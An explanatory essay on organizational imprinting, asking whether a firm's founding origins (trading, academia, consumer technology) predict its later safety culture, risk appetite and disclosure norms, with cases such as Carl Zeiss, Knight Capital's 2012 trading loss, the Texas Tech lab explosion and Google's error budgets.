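# How an organization's origins shape its later safety culture and risk appetite

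## What imprinting, safety culture and risk appetite mean

Organizational imprinting is the process by which a firm, agency or laboratory takes on features of its surroundings while it is new and keeps them after those surroundings change. Sociologists and management scholars use the idea to explain why organizations often do similar work in different ways. An organization's origin here means the industry, profession or institution that its founders, first staff and first working habits came from. In dangerous work, the question is whether an origin in trading, academia, consumer technology or defence has a lasting effect on how an organization handles danger, how much risk it accepts and how much it tells outsiders.

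Suppose two firms make large lithium batteries for the electricity grid. These batteries occasionally catch fire. Commodity traders started one firm and chemistry professors started the other. Ten years later, both sell to the same kind of customer under the same fire code, and most of the people who were there at the beginning have left. A routine test at each firm finds a cell that overheats. Would knowing who started each firm help an outsider guess which would stop production, ship on schedule or warn its customers?

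It is easy to invent a story linking a firm's origins to its later decisions. A firm founded by traders, who price risk for a living, might pull the faulty batch, or it might calculate the odds of a fire, find them acceptable and ship. A firm founded by professors, who are used to publishing, might announce the fault, or its staff might find the fault interesting and keep the line running to study it. A story that fits every outcome can't be used to predict one, and much talk about corporate "DNA" has this problem. Doing better requires defining imprinting, safety culture and risk appetite.

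### Imprinting

The idea goes back to a chapter on social structure that the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe wrote for a 1965 handbook of organization research. The argument appeared again in 1986 as *Social structure and the founding of organizations*. Stinchcombe observed that organizations of a given type tend to date from the same period and to share a basic structure that changes little afterwards. People can invent only the forms of organization that the "social technology" of their time supports. Once a form becomes possible and suits some purpose, founders set up many organizations that use it, and it lasts because it works and because people come to take it for granted.

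Urban construction was one of Stinchcombe's examples. A customer signs a contract with a builder, who hires separate firms of specialized craft workers, many of them in craft unions. European cities developed this arrangement before the industrial revolution. It needed dense settlement, guild-like bodies that trained craftsmen outside the family, courts that enforced contracts, and wage workers who could move between employers, all of which farming societies normally lacked. The guilds have gone, and the materials and machines have changed almost completely, but a homeowner who hires a contractor today still uses much the same arrangement.

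In his 1965 chapter, Stinchcombe traced the differences between eras to economic and technical conditions, the elites who controlled the resources a new organization needed, and the labour market, according to *Social Structure & Organizations*, a guide to the chapter from the podcast Talking About Organizations. These conditions combine in many ways, so the model is not deterministic. Many new forms also fail early, a hazard Stinchcombe called the liability of newness.

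Stinchcombe's account is of limited use for the battery firms, for two reasons. He was writing about types of organization, such as the whole craft-based building trade, so his account gives no direct reason to expect two firms that started in the same year to differ. He also explained the survival of the building trade's old form in two ways, saying that it still suits the problems of building and that tradition and vested interest protect it. History is useful to a forecaster only if tradition and vested interest are responsible. If the craft form survives because it is still the best way to build a house, anyone who understood building could predict it without knowing the trade's history.

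In *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik turned the observation into a definition that applies to a single firm or person as well as to an industry. They define imprinting as a process in which something passes through a brief period of susceptibility, develops characteristics that reflect prominent features of its environment during that period, and keeps those characteristics even when the environment later changes a great deal. A claim about imprinting needs to meet all three parts of this definition.

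Imprinting requires a sensitive period, a short time when the organization is unusually open to outside influence. This is usually its founding, though Marquis and Tilcsik allow for later periods, so a merger, a crisis or a wave of hiring could imprint an organization again. The characteristic must also reflect the surroundings of that period. If the traders' firm pays large annual bonuses, there should be evidence that trading houses did so when the firm began. Finally, the characteristic must outlast those surroundings. If a battery firm still behaves like a trading house because its owners, customers and recruits all still come from trading houses, its behavior reflects its present environment and is not an imprint.

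Imprinting is easy to confuse with path dependence, in which an early event, sometimes a trivial one, sets off a chain of steps that each make the next step in the same direction easier. Suppose the professors' firm wins its first contract from a hospital by luck, buys test equipment to suit hospitals, and then finds hospitals the easiest customers to win. Ten years later, it is a very cautious firm. This is path dependence because the caution built up step by step from a chance event, and it need not resemble anything in the university that the founders left. An imprint needs no chance event or chain of steps, but it must resemble something in the environment the founders came from.

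A cohort effect, by contrast, is a similarity among organizations founded at the same time. Imprinting can produce one, as when every firm founded in a boom picks up the habits of that period, but so can other things, such as a recession that hits a whole cohort at the same vulnerable age. Imprinting can also make members of a cohort differ. The two battery firms started in the same year, so they should be alike if only a cohort effect is at work, but different if their founders' professions shaped them.

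### Safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Other writers took it up without agreeing on what it meant, so the panel tried to settle its meaning in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The panel defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority for nuclear plant safety issues to "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

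The panel divided safety culture into a framework, which management is responsible for, and the attitudes of staff at every level working within it. Good procedures are necessary, but following them mechanically is not enough. Staff also need to be alert, use sound judgement and feel accountable. Since attitudes can't be observed directly, the panel looked for visible signs of them, such as an independent internal unit that scrutinizes safety practice and reports to senior managers, enough staff to do the work without rushing, and a written policy that puts safety above the production schedule. The panel expected every operator to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it attached a list of questions for organizations to ask themselves.

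The 1991 definition describes a good safety culture, so it is hard to use for comparing firms, since a careless organization has shared habits too. For comparison, safety culture can be defined neutrally as the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization's members treat danger when no rule settles the matter. Both battery firms can follow the fire code when a failure is one its drafters thought of, but when a cell runs hot within the legal limit, employees' response depends on habit.

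The panel attributed these habits mainly to present conditions. In its view, national legislation sets the basis for safety culture, and senior managers' policies create the working environment and shape how individuals behave. Anyone who thinks an organization's origins matter has to show what they add beyond the effects of law and management.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn engineers against trying to build a safety culture like any other component. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture as if it were an operating system to install. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) had found three ideas of culture in talk about safety: an attitude that causes behaviour, a feature of the organization that managers engineer, and something that emerges from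 daily practice and stays indeterminate. She found the first two inadequate, although they were popular.

Kroll and colleagues treat culture as a historically produced set of norms, meanings and practices that makes some actions possible and legitimate but does not carry them out. A culture may permit a junior pilot to override a senior one, for example, but the override holds only if the organization has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch.

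This warning both supports and complicates the theory of imprinting. If culture is a product of history, an organization's early history is a reasonable place to look for its source. But if no consultant can install a safety culture, founders cannot simply install one on the first day either, and whatever they began has to survive in what people do each week, through hiring, training and other means whose effects need separate evidence.

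### Risk appetite and disclosure norms

Risk appetite is a term from finance and management, and it has official definitions. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which an international body of financial authorities drew up for large banks and their supervisors, defines it as "the aggregate level and types of risk" that an institution is willing to assume, within its capacity, to achieve its objectives. The Board noted that the vocabulary varied between countries and even inside single institutions, so it separated several neighbouring terms:

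- Risk capacity is the most risk the institution could take on before breaching its constraints, such as capital rules and obligations to depositors.
- Risk limits divide the overall appetite among business lines and kinds of risk.
- The risk profile is an assessment of the risk the institution is carrying at a given moment.

In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *risk appetite* for any kind of organization as the types and amount of risk the organization is "willing to accept in its pursuit of value".

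The banking definition of risk appetite focuses mainly on losses to the institution and uses measures based on earnings, capital and liquidity. But a battery fire may harm the neighbours far more than the manufacturer. For hazardous work, it is therefore more useful to define risk appetite slightly more broadly, as how much chance of loss or harm to anyone an organization knowingly accepts in pursuit of its aims.

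It can be hard to tell whether an organization is taking a risk knowingly. Kroll and colleagues recount how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, ran a stress test that showed its bond portfolio was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and failed in the run that followed. In the Financial Stability Board's terms, the bank changed its estimate of its risk profile but kept the risk. A written statement would have been a poor guide to this bank's risk appetite, and an organization's response to a bad test result is often better evidence.

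Risk appetite also differs from safety culture in who sets it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) lists culture and risk appetite as separate internal factors and treats risk appetite as a reflection of leadership's strategic direction. The Financial Stability Board likewise expects a bank's board to approve its risk appetite and be able to adapt it as markets change. If practice follows these documents, a new chief executive can change risk appetite in a quarter, and founding conditions should affect it less than they affect habits on the factory floor. This is a guess based on how the two are supposed to work, and the evidence may contradict it.

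A disclosure norm is an organization's settled expectation about what it tells outsiders, such as its methods, test results and accidents. The idea owes much to the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1985). In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, they suggested that scientific and technological research differ mainly in the communities that do them, and found several of the usual explanations deficient, including how abstract the knowledge is and who pays for it. Scientists feel a greater urgency to disclose their findings, and a reward system that credits whoever is first supports the habit. Technologists care about the private income a discovery can bring, which often depends on keeping others out. Two people doing identical work could therefore differ over whether to publish it because they learned the work in different communities.

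This is the most promising basis for a link between an organization's origin and its later conduct, though it is narrower than it looks. Scientists' norm of publishing openly covers discoveries, and they get no credit for being the first to report a fire. The professors' firm might publish its battery chemistry freely but keep quiet about its accidents.

### How the three come apart

Openness, safety culture and risk appetite are separate traits, though people often assume that an open organization must be a careful one. The US Navy's submarine force is among the more secretive organizations in the world, and it knowingly sends crews into danger. Yet it takes great care over its submarines' hulls through SUBSAFE, a programme of strict quality assurance. Kroll and colleagues count one submarine lost in an accident since the programme began, the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical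 work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to get it back to sea faster during the Cold War. This was the force's worst lapse, and it came when operational pressure overrode its usual care. An organization can also be open but careless. A start-up could publish all its test results, including the bad ones, and ship the product the same day.

So an origin might predict one of the three and be unrelated to the others. For example, evidence that former academics publish more doesn't show that they run safer factories.

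### When origin counts

Origin matters, for the purpose of judging an organization today, only if it improves a prediction already based on the organization's present market, regulator and leaders. In symbols, let *Y* be the behaviour in question, say whether a firm stops the line after a failed test. Let *P* stand for present conditions and *O* for origin. Origin passes the test if

error of the best forecast of *Y* from *P* and *O* < error of the best forecast of *Y* from *P* alone,

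and if this holds for firms that the forecaster did not use to work out the rule.

An invented example shows why the comparison has to take this form. Suppose professors founded fifty battery firms and traders founded another fifty. Forty of the professors' firms answer to a strict regulator and ten to a lax one, while for the traders' firms the numbers are reversed. Under the strict regulator, 80 percent of firms stop the line after a failed test, whoever founded them, and under the lax one 20 percent do. As a result, thirty-four of the professors' firms stop the line, against sixteen of the traders', even though knowing who founded a firm doesn't help predict whether it stops the line once its regulator is known.

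The test is hard and, in one respect, arguably unfair. Professors may have chosen to set up where the rules were strict because they were cautious people. Their origin would then have shaped everything that followed, but the test would not count its influence because that influence now runs entirely through the regulator. A historian would object to that, but an investor or inspector need not, because they can observe the regulator directly and only want to know whether the founding story adds any information.

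The effect of leaders is harder to separate from the effect of origins. In a young firm the founder is often still in charge, and then data from that firm alone can't distinguish the two. Firms whose founders have left are more informative, as are firms with different origins that ended up in the same market under the same regulator. Even in these firms, an accident can change an organization's habits, as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 did for American nuclear operators. The liability of newness also removes some firms from the sample. If the most reckless of the traders' firms burned down in their third year, those still operating in their tenth will look as careful as the professors' firms.

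## How founding conditions persist, and the theories that say they fade

Many organizations carry on for decades after their founders retire, sell up or die. A founding habit can last that long only if other people have reasons to keep it up. *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) describes how people acquire those reasons. By then Edgar Schein, who taught management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had watched a dozen or more entrepreneurs over several decades.

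### How a founding habit gets passed on

Founders usually begin with a theory of how to succeed. Schein thought they drew it from the culture they grew up in, and their earlier jobs seem to matter too. Lee and Battilana studied more than 700 founders of social ventures, organizations set up to meet a social need. They found evidence that some had picked up a commercial outlook from past workplaces and built it into the new venture.

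In Schein's account, a founder's theory becomes part of the culture only after the founder gets the group to act on it. If it seems to work, people keep acting on it. If it keeps working, they stop seeing it as a choice and teach it to newcomers as the correct way to do things. One of the founders Schein describes, "A", built a large chain of stores by giving customers credit and always accepting returns. A took the chain's growth as proof that these principles were right and held to them for life.

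Schein's process is worrying for dangerous work because it can preserve a careless habit as well as a careful one. A shopkeeper who gives credit too freely finds out within months, but a battery maker that skips a test may have years of good results because fires are rare. During those years, its staff learn that skipping the test works.

Early decisions about structure also carry habits forward. Suppose the battery firm's first tester reports to the head of production. Every later tester joins that department, and the person responsible for output has a say over each test, though no one decided that this was wise. Some evidence suggests that early structures last. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016), in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, cite research by Beckman and Burton, who found that firms starting with a more complex set of departments later developed more complete ones.

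A culture can also last because of who joins and who stays, without anybody changing their mind. Another of Schein's founders, "C", ran a manufacturing company on open argument and individual responsibility. Over ten years it tended to hire and keep assertive, individualistic people who liked working that way. Schein wrote that newcomers who don't share a young firm's assumptions are likely to leave, either because they are uncomfortable or because their colleagues push them out as disruptive. A later section covers the statistical evidence for this process.

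Those who stay learn mostly by watching. Schein listed ten ways leaders pass on their assumptions, from written creeds to the unspoken criteria for promotion. He thought the most powerful were the example leaders set, what they pay attention to, and how they react in a crisis. C, for instance, would forgive managers for a poor result but never for not knowing about it. Managers who overran a budget without warning anyone got a public reprimand, whatever the cause. Staff at a firm like that would probably report a bad safety test early too, though Schein did not look at safety.

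Stories of early success also help founding conditions persist, and they can mislead. C's engineers had guessed correctly what the first customers wanted, so they went on trusting their own judgement over reports from sales and marketing. When the market changed, parts of the company could not take in customers' complaints. *When past and present collide*, a case study of a large organization, describes how members kept alive a shared memory of life as a technical expert, which conflicted with their present experience.

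Founders do not automatically pass their own values on to their organizations. Schein's founder "B" set up a chain of financial firms, found people to run them and mostly left them alone. The firms' cultures differed greatly, depending on whom B had put in charge.

### Carl Zeiss, 1846 to 1990

Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, traced several of these routes over almost 150 years at a single firm, Carl Zeiss, the German maker of microscopes and other optical instruments. Becker made six trips to the archives of Zeiss and its sister glassworks, Schott, collected more than 300 documents, and compared them with published histories.

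Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena in 1846, firmly believing that instruments had to be made with great precision and that lenses should be designed by calculation. Calculating lens designs was not yet possible, and a mathematician whom Zeiss asked to work out the theory died in 1854 without succeeding. In 1865 Zeiss turned to Ernst Abbe, a physicist at Jena University, who had a working theory of the microscope by 1872. Abbe became co-owner in 1876 and ran the firm after Zeiss died in 1888.

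Becker found that Zeiss and Abbe's ways of working became the firm's through early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules. As the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees in 1872 to more than 350 in 1889, the two men divided the work to suit their two ideas. They created specialist jobs in calculation, technical drawing and measurement, and Abbe then gave each specialism its own offices. Later managers added more offices of the same kind, and the number of calculation offices rose from two in 1899 to five by 1943.

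The teaching could be fierce. Zeiss once silently inspected a worker's microscope stands, smashed them one by one with a hammer, and told the man they were finished with each other. Abbe questioned one new employee, Max Fischer, for two hours a day for two years. In 1891 Abbe transferred the firm to a foundation, whose statutes had 122 paragraphs and required at least one scientist on the board.

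The Second World War removed much of what might have preserved all this. The firm lost its patent documents, its technical drawings and many of its people. The US Army took 77 of the most important staff west, where they started a second Zeiss, while the original firm ended up in East Germany. Both firms set up calculation offices, drawing offices and measurement units again. Four decades after the split, the distributions of their patents across technology classes had a correlation of 0.93, according to research by Kogut and Zander that Becker cites. The eastern firm had been working under central planning, and East Germany had suspended the statutes in 1948, so the statutes' legal force alone can't explain the similarity.

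This result is less surprising than it looks because the 77 staff had learned their trade at Jena. It shows that habits can survive the loss of documents and buildings if trained people remain. Lens designers also tend to keep designing lenses, whoever founded their firm. The way Zeiss organized research is better evidence, because it differed from the practice of many contemporary firms. Between the wars, when many firms had set up central research departments, Zeiss still left development to the heads of its product departments, as Abbe had. The West German firm kept that arrangement, in principle, until 1966.

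Becker chose Zeiss because historians had already remarked on how little it changed. The case can therefore show how founding habits last, but not how often they do.

The Zeiss case also offers little support for predicting a firm's conduct from its founder's trade. Zeiss was a trained craftsman who disliked how other craftsmen worked, complaining in 1855 of the "relentless rigmarole of trial and error" among lens makers. A forecast based on the habits of lens makers would have been wrong about his firm. Abbe's university training fits the outcome better, but Zeiss had gone looking for someone like Abbe. Schein's textbook *Organizational Culture and Leadership* begins its chapter on founders with a similar puzzle, that companies with similar environments, technologies and tasks, and founders of similar origins, can operate in entirely different ways. So founders can have a lasting effect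 even if their origins are a poor guide to what it will be.

### A venture whose founders left early

Zeiss and Abbe had more than half a century between them to train their successors. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, closely observed the daily life of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Their ethnography covered its members, its new leaders and the pressures on it from outside.

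Ordinary members kept the founders' imprint going after the founders left, which De Cuyper and colleagues call imprint reinforcement. The venture was also re-imprinted after the founding period, through two processes they call imprint reforming and imprint coupling. Becker, summarizing the study, adds that people made changes acceptable by relating them to the original imprint. The result was a "sedimented" imprint, with later layers on top of the first. The original imprint remained, but its function and expression had changed.

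De Cuyper's doctoral thesis, *Doing good while making profit*, also contains an ethnography of a social venture. The venture's initial imprint attracted people with particular social identities, and these members went on shaping the venture after its founding. This helps explain why members would preserve the imprint, since those who joined because of what the founders stood for had their own reasons to defend it.

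A change in a habit's function matters a great deal for safety. Imagine that the professors' battery firm from the previous section began by publishing every test result, as scientists do. Twenty years later it still publishes results, but the sales department chooses which ones, in order to win customers. An outsider would conclude that the founding habit had survived, but anyone using the published results to judge the risk of a fire would be badly misled. It's hard to know from a single venture how common such changes are, but they are a good reason to check what a habit now does as well as whether it still exists.

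### Why founding habits might fade

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the best-known reason to expect organizations to lose their differences. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 article), they argued that once a set of organizations forms a recognizable field, its members grow more alike even as each tries to change. They called this isomorphism, and they thought the state and the professions now drove it more than market competition did.

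"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organizations more alike. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by organizations that a firm depends on, such as regulators and large customers. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation. It is most tempting when goals are vague or the technology is poorly understood, because copying a respected rival is easier to defend than guessing. Normative isomorphism comes from professions. People with the same degrees and licences approach problems in similar ways, and they keep doing so when they change employers.

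Hazardous new industries seem likely to produce this convergence, because the technology is uncertain, the regulator writes one set of rules for everyone, and companies hire from the same small pool of experts. On this view, the battery firms founded by traders and by professors might differ for a few years and then converge, after which their origins would matter little.

Rules and imitation act most directly on what outsiders can see, such as procedures and job titles, so two firms could adopt identical manuals and still differ in safety culture. Shared professional training is also a kind of origin. If every battery firm hired its first safety staff from the same chemistry departments, the firms might be alike because of where those people trained, and it would be hard to tell whether imprinting or isomorphism was responsible.

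A blunter view is that conduct depends on whoever is in charge now and what they gain or lose by it. Schein gave this some support in a talk excerpted in Human Synergistics' *A Preview of Organizational Culture and Leadership from Edgar Schein*, where he said that a new chief executive often arrives, finds reforms that people lower down have made, and "changes everything overnight". But in 1983 he had written that an outsider with new assumptions would usually find a strong founding culture too hard to change, and would either give up or be forced out. Both remarks can be true if a recent reform in the middle of a firm is much easier to undo than what the founder taught. Schein thought lasting change came through "hybrids", insiders who kept the core beliefs but had also learned something else. One founder, "D", had prized autonomy above all. When the firm became too hard to coordinate, D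 began to look to manufacturing managers who shared that belief but had also learned discipline on the factory floor.

The case for present leaders is stronger where founders still hold power. Favero and colleagues cite Nelson's finding that founders had more influence after a stock-market listing if they were still chief executive, and Boeker's finding that the survival of a firm's first strategy depended partly on how much of the firm its founding managers still owned. An apparent imprint may therefore reflect the current influence of founders who are still executives or large shareholders.

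Schein thought founders were willing to take moderate risks on their own authority, while professional managers were more cautious and needed others' support. If so, a firm's risk appetite should fall when its founder leaves, whatever industry the founder came from. Schein based the contrast on his own observation and called it partly a stereotype, though one with a firm basis in reality.

Accidents could also override the founding. In Schein's account, a habit lasts because people believe it works, and a disaster can badly damage that belief. Staff also watch their leaders closely in a crisis, and Schein thought leaders' reactions to crises taught some of the strongest lessons in any culture. This fits Marquis and Tilcsik's view that sensitive periods can recur. On that view, researchers should study a firm's founding less and its last serious accident more. But people interpret accidents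 using the assumptions they already have. C's engineers had plenty of evidence that customers were unhappy, and for a long time some of them could not take it in.

### Whether researchers have shown imprinting or assumed it

Favero and colleagues criticize much of the literature for taking imprinting for granted and never explaining it. A typical study reports a correlation between some feature of a firm's founding and some feature of the firm years later. Simsek, Fox and Heavey called what happens in between a black box. In *What's Past Is Prologue* (2015), they also found that the theory and evidence had become too fragmented to give a clear understanding of how imprinting works. The historians Kipping and Üsdiken, whom Favero and colleagues quote, objected that such studies look back from the present to a "stylized past" and largely ignore the years between.

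The theory's looseness makes this worse. Favero and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, list what can happen to an imprint: it can persist (perhaps with a new function), grow stronger, decay, or merge with later imprints. All of these probably happen, but the list predicts nothing unless the theory also specifies when to expect each.

Organizations' accounts of their own history also need careful reading. Favero and colleagues argue that managers reinterpret a firm's past as they compete over its future, so a founding story may reflect the outcome of a recent dispute more than the founding itself. Becker acknowledges a related weakness in the Zeiss archives, where employees wrote the documents and chose which to keep. A convincing study would use records from the founding period to establish what the founders' surroundings were like, trace founding habits through the years that followed,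 and count those that died out as well as those that lasted.

### What each theory predicts

The rival theories predict different outcomes of the same events, so they can be tested against one another. The predictions below are simplified, and more than one process can operate at once.

| Event | Imprinting | Isomorphism | Present leaders and incentives | Re-imprinting by accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
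| The founder leaves | Habits last where staff, structures and rules carry them, though their function may change | Little changes, because the field already sets the habits | Habits change with the successor, especially if the founder also gives up ownership | Little changes unless a crisis forced the founder out |
| The firm enters a new industry | It brings its old habits and handles danger differently from established firms | It comes to resemble established firms, fastest where the technology is uncertain | It responds to the new customers, profits and penalties | Old habits last until the first serious accident there |
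| An accident happens | Firms with different origins respond differently to similar accidents | One response spreads across the field, even to firms that had no accident | Conduct changes if leaders lose their jobs or money, and slips back as the cost fades | The firm forms new habits that outlast the people who remember the accident |
| A regulator imposes common rules | Procedures converge, but differences remain where no rule applies | Firms converge, and their origins stop mattering | Firms comply as far as the penalties make it worthwhile | Rules alone change little unless an accident has already shaken the firm |

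## What work in trading, academia, consumer technology and defence teaches about risk and disclosure

People who start an organization in a new field may bring habits from their old one. A forecaster trying to predict how they will handle a dangerous product, and what they will disclose about it, most needs to know how people in the old field discover their mistakes, who bears the resulting losses, and what they tell outsiders.

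*Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book about keeping its services running, is one of the few first-hand comparisons of how industries handle risk and disclosure. It draws on interviews with a dozen Google engineers who had earlier worked in fields such as trading, defence and nuclear power. Most fields had only one or two interviewees, and all of them had left for Google, so accident investigations deserve more weight where they exist.

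### Trading

A trader's mistakes usually show up the same day, because each evening the firm values the trader's holdings at market prices and calculates a profit or loss that is hard to dispute. In December 2006 the mortgage business of Goldman Sachs, an American investment bank, lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but David Viniar, then the bank's chief financial officer, later told the *New York Times* that the streak prompted managers to meet to discuss it. Goldman then cut its exposure to mortgages, and the market for risky ones collapsed the following year.

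Daily results are a poor guide to rare dangers. Someone who sells insurance against a crash collects a little money almost every day and looks successful until the crash comes, as the trading unit of the insurer AIG did before 2008. Similarly, a battery maker that skips a test can look safe if it has no fires for years.

Position limits partly make up for this by capping how much of one thing a trader or group may hold, however good the bet looks. At some firms a separate team enforces the rules. John Li, who had worked at a firm that traded its own money, told Google that the firm's enforcement team responded to any abnormality by shutting the system down first, on the reasoning that "if we aren't trading, we aren't losing money." Only that team could restart it, however much profit the traders thought they were missing.

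A trading firm bears most of the loss from its bad trades, so its owners have a strong reason to impose limits. They have little reason to tell outsiders how the firm trades, because a strategy soon stops making money once rivals copy it. Regulators see more than the public does. Since 2011, for example, US brokers with direct access to stock exchanges have had to keep a written description of their risk controls, and their chief executives must certify the controls each year.

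Knight Capital was a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that ran for 45 minutes. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error to an update of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had once stopped buying or selling when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight's programmers moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the rest. The update reused an old setting that switched this program back on. When 212 customer orders came in, the server kept sending new orders to the market, and Knight made over 4 million trades. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion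 of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to any control that could stop the orders. The main monitoring screen did not show position limits, so staff had to know them already. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program there too.

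One of Knight's trading groups automatically stopped certain strategies when their losses reached a limit. So the firm had the habit Li described, but applied it to traders' bets and not to the software that passed on customers' orders. Ten months earlier, one of Knight's desks had accidentally used test data as live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

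The market access rule was already in force but did not prevent this. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under the rule. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

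### Academia

Academics mostly learn of their mistakes from other academics. Reviewers criticize a paper before a journal accepts it, and rivals may try to repeat the work afterwards. These checks can take months or years, and they test a laboratory's findings more than its safety. Credit for being first encourages academics to work quickly and share their discoveries, but not to report accidents. When the US Chemical Safety Board examined university laboratories, it had preliminary information on 120 incidents since 2001, but there was no national system for reporting them.

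In academic laboratories, the people most exposed to danger are often students. On 7 January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury when a compound exploded. The CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reports that the two professors leading the research on detecting explosives had told some students to make no more than 100 milligrams of any compound. They never wrote the limit down and assumed that senior students would pass it on. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was small enough.

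The injured student and a first-year colleague wanted a single batch large enough for all their tests, partly because they worried separate batches would differ, which is a sound scientific concern. They made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, without asking the professors. Small amounts had not exploded when wet, so they assumed a large amount would not either. The older student took off his goggles after breaking up some clumps, then came back to stir the compound one more time, and it detonated.

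No one with authority was checking the laboratories. The CSB described "fiefdoms" in which professors answered to a head of department in theory but did much as they pleased. University safety staff often found violations in the chemistry laboratories and reported them to the professor and the head of department, but in many cases nobody fixed them. The safety staff could not close a laboratory, and they worked for the university's facilities office, which had no power over research. Some professors thought the staff were "building a case" against them with the reports.

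Yet about three years earlier, a professor's routine question may have prevented a disaster in the same research groups. A student had mixed up the units and made 30 grams of an explosive. When the student presented the work at a group meeting, a professor asked how much there was and immediately divided it into smaller, safer quantities. The student who later lost three fingers saw this happen. But nobody reported it outside the groups or turned the lesson into a written rule, and some students who joined later never heard about it.

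After the explosion, a panel of experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for all the universities in the programme, based on a Navy estimate that this amount could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors set their own limit at 50 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security, which funded the research, added safety conditions to its agreements with universities. In 2014 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Safe Science*, a report on academic chemistry. It recommended that universities consider a professor's contribution to safety when deciding on promotion and pay, and let people report accidents and near misses without punishment. Both recommendations are meant to tie safety to academics' existing interest in their careers and in sharing information.

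### Consumer technology

A company that runs a website can release a new feature to 1 percent of its users, watch what happens, and withdraw it within minutes. Its engineers find mistakes by measuring what users experience, often before many users have noticed. The *Introduction* to Google's book on reliability attributes about 70 percent of outages to changes in a running system, so gradual release and quick reversal matter a great deal. When a release fails, each affected user bears a small loss, and the company loses some revenue and trust.

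In one incident from the same book, an engineer sent out a faulty settings change on a Friday and Google's public services began crashing almost all at once. The engineer reversed the change within five minutes, and the services began to recover. Google's staff write a review after every significant outage and share it widely inside the company. The reviews do not blame individuals, so that people will be frank about what went wrong. Outsiders can see that a site is down, but the company decides how much to tell them about why.

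Benjamin Treynor Sloss founded the team that does this work in 2003, after a career spent entirely in software engineering, and designed it to suit a software engineer. Treynor Sloss wrote in the book that the team "remains true to its origins". That is a founder's opinion, but such a plain claim of imprinting is rare.

The team's best-known invention is the error budget, which sets how much failure a service may have. Managers first choose an availability target, the share of the time that the service has to work. The rest is the budget:

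error budget = (1 − availability target) × length of the period

With a target of 99.9 percent, the downtime budget is 0.1 percent of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or 43.2 minutes, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Suppose a bad release takes the service down for 20 minutes on the 5th and another does so for 15 minutes on the 12th. The team has 8.2 minutes left and would be wise to slow down and test more. If a third outage lasts 10 minutes, the budget is gone, and the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the next period. With a target of 99.99 percent, the budget would have been 4.32 minutes, and the first outage would have exceeded it.

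Google usually sets error budgets by the quarter and counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, according to its *Embracing Risk*. Its engineers treat the availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because extra reliability costs money and delays new features. In one example, a service earns $1 million and the team could raise its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. That would bring in about $900 more, so the team should do it only if it costs less than $900.

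An error budget is an unusually good statement of risk appetite. The number is public within the company, monitoring software measures it, and exceeding it has an agreed consequence. But it works only if reliability engineers have the power to stop a release and managers back them. A team that is struggling to launch new features can also enlarge its budget by lowering the availability target. That can be a sensible business decision, but it can also resemble what Silicon Valley Bank did when it changed the assumptions in a risk model after a bad result.

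Adding up minutes of failure makes sense only if one minute is about as bad as another and the harm ends when the service comes back. This is roughly true of a search engine, where someone who gets an error can try again later. It isn't true of batteries. If a firm sells a million cells and 99.9 percent of them are safe, the other 1,000 could still cause fires, and the damage from a fire can't be undone. Neighbours who lose their homes also gain nothing from the firm's faster launch, whereas users of a website at least get the new features.

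Google's engineers saw this limit from the start. Treynor Sloss named pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the rule that perfect reliability is the wrong goal. Google also gave the example of an address book that shows one user's private contacts to another, and thought it right to take the whole service down while engineers fixed the problem. A simple count of failed requests might miss such a problem because the page loads normally.

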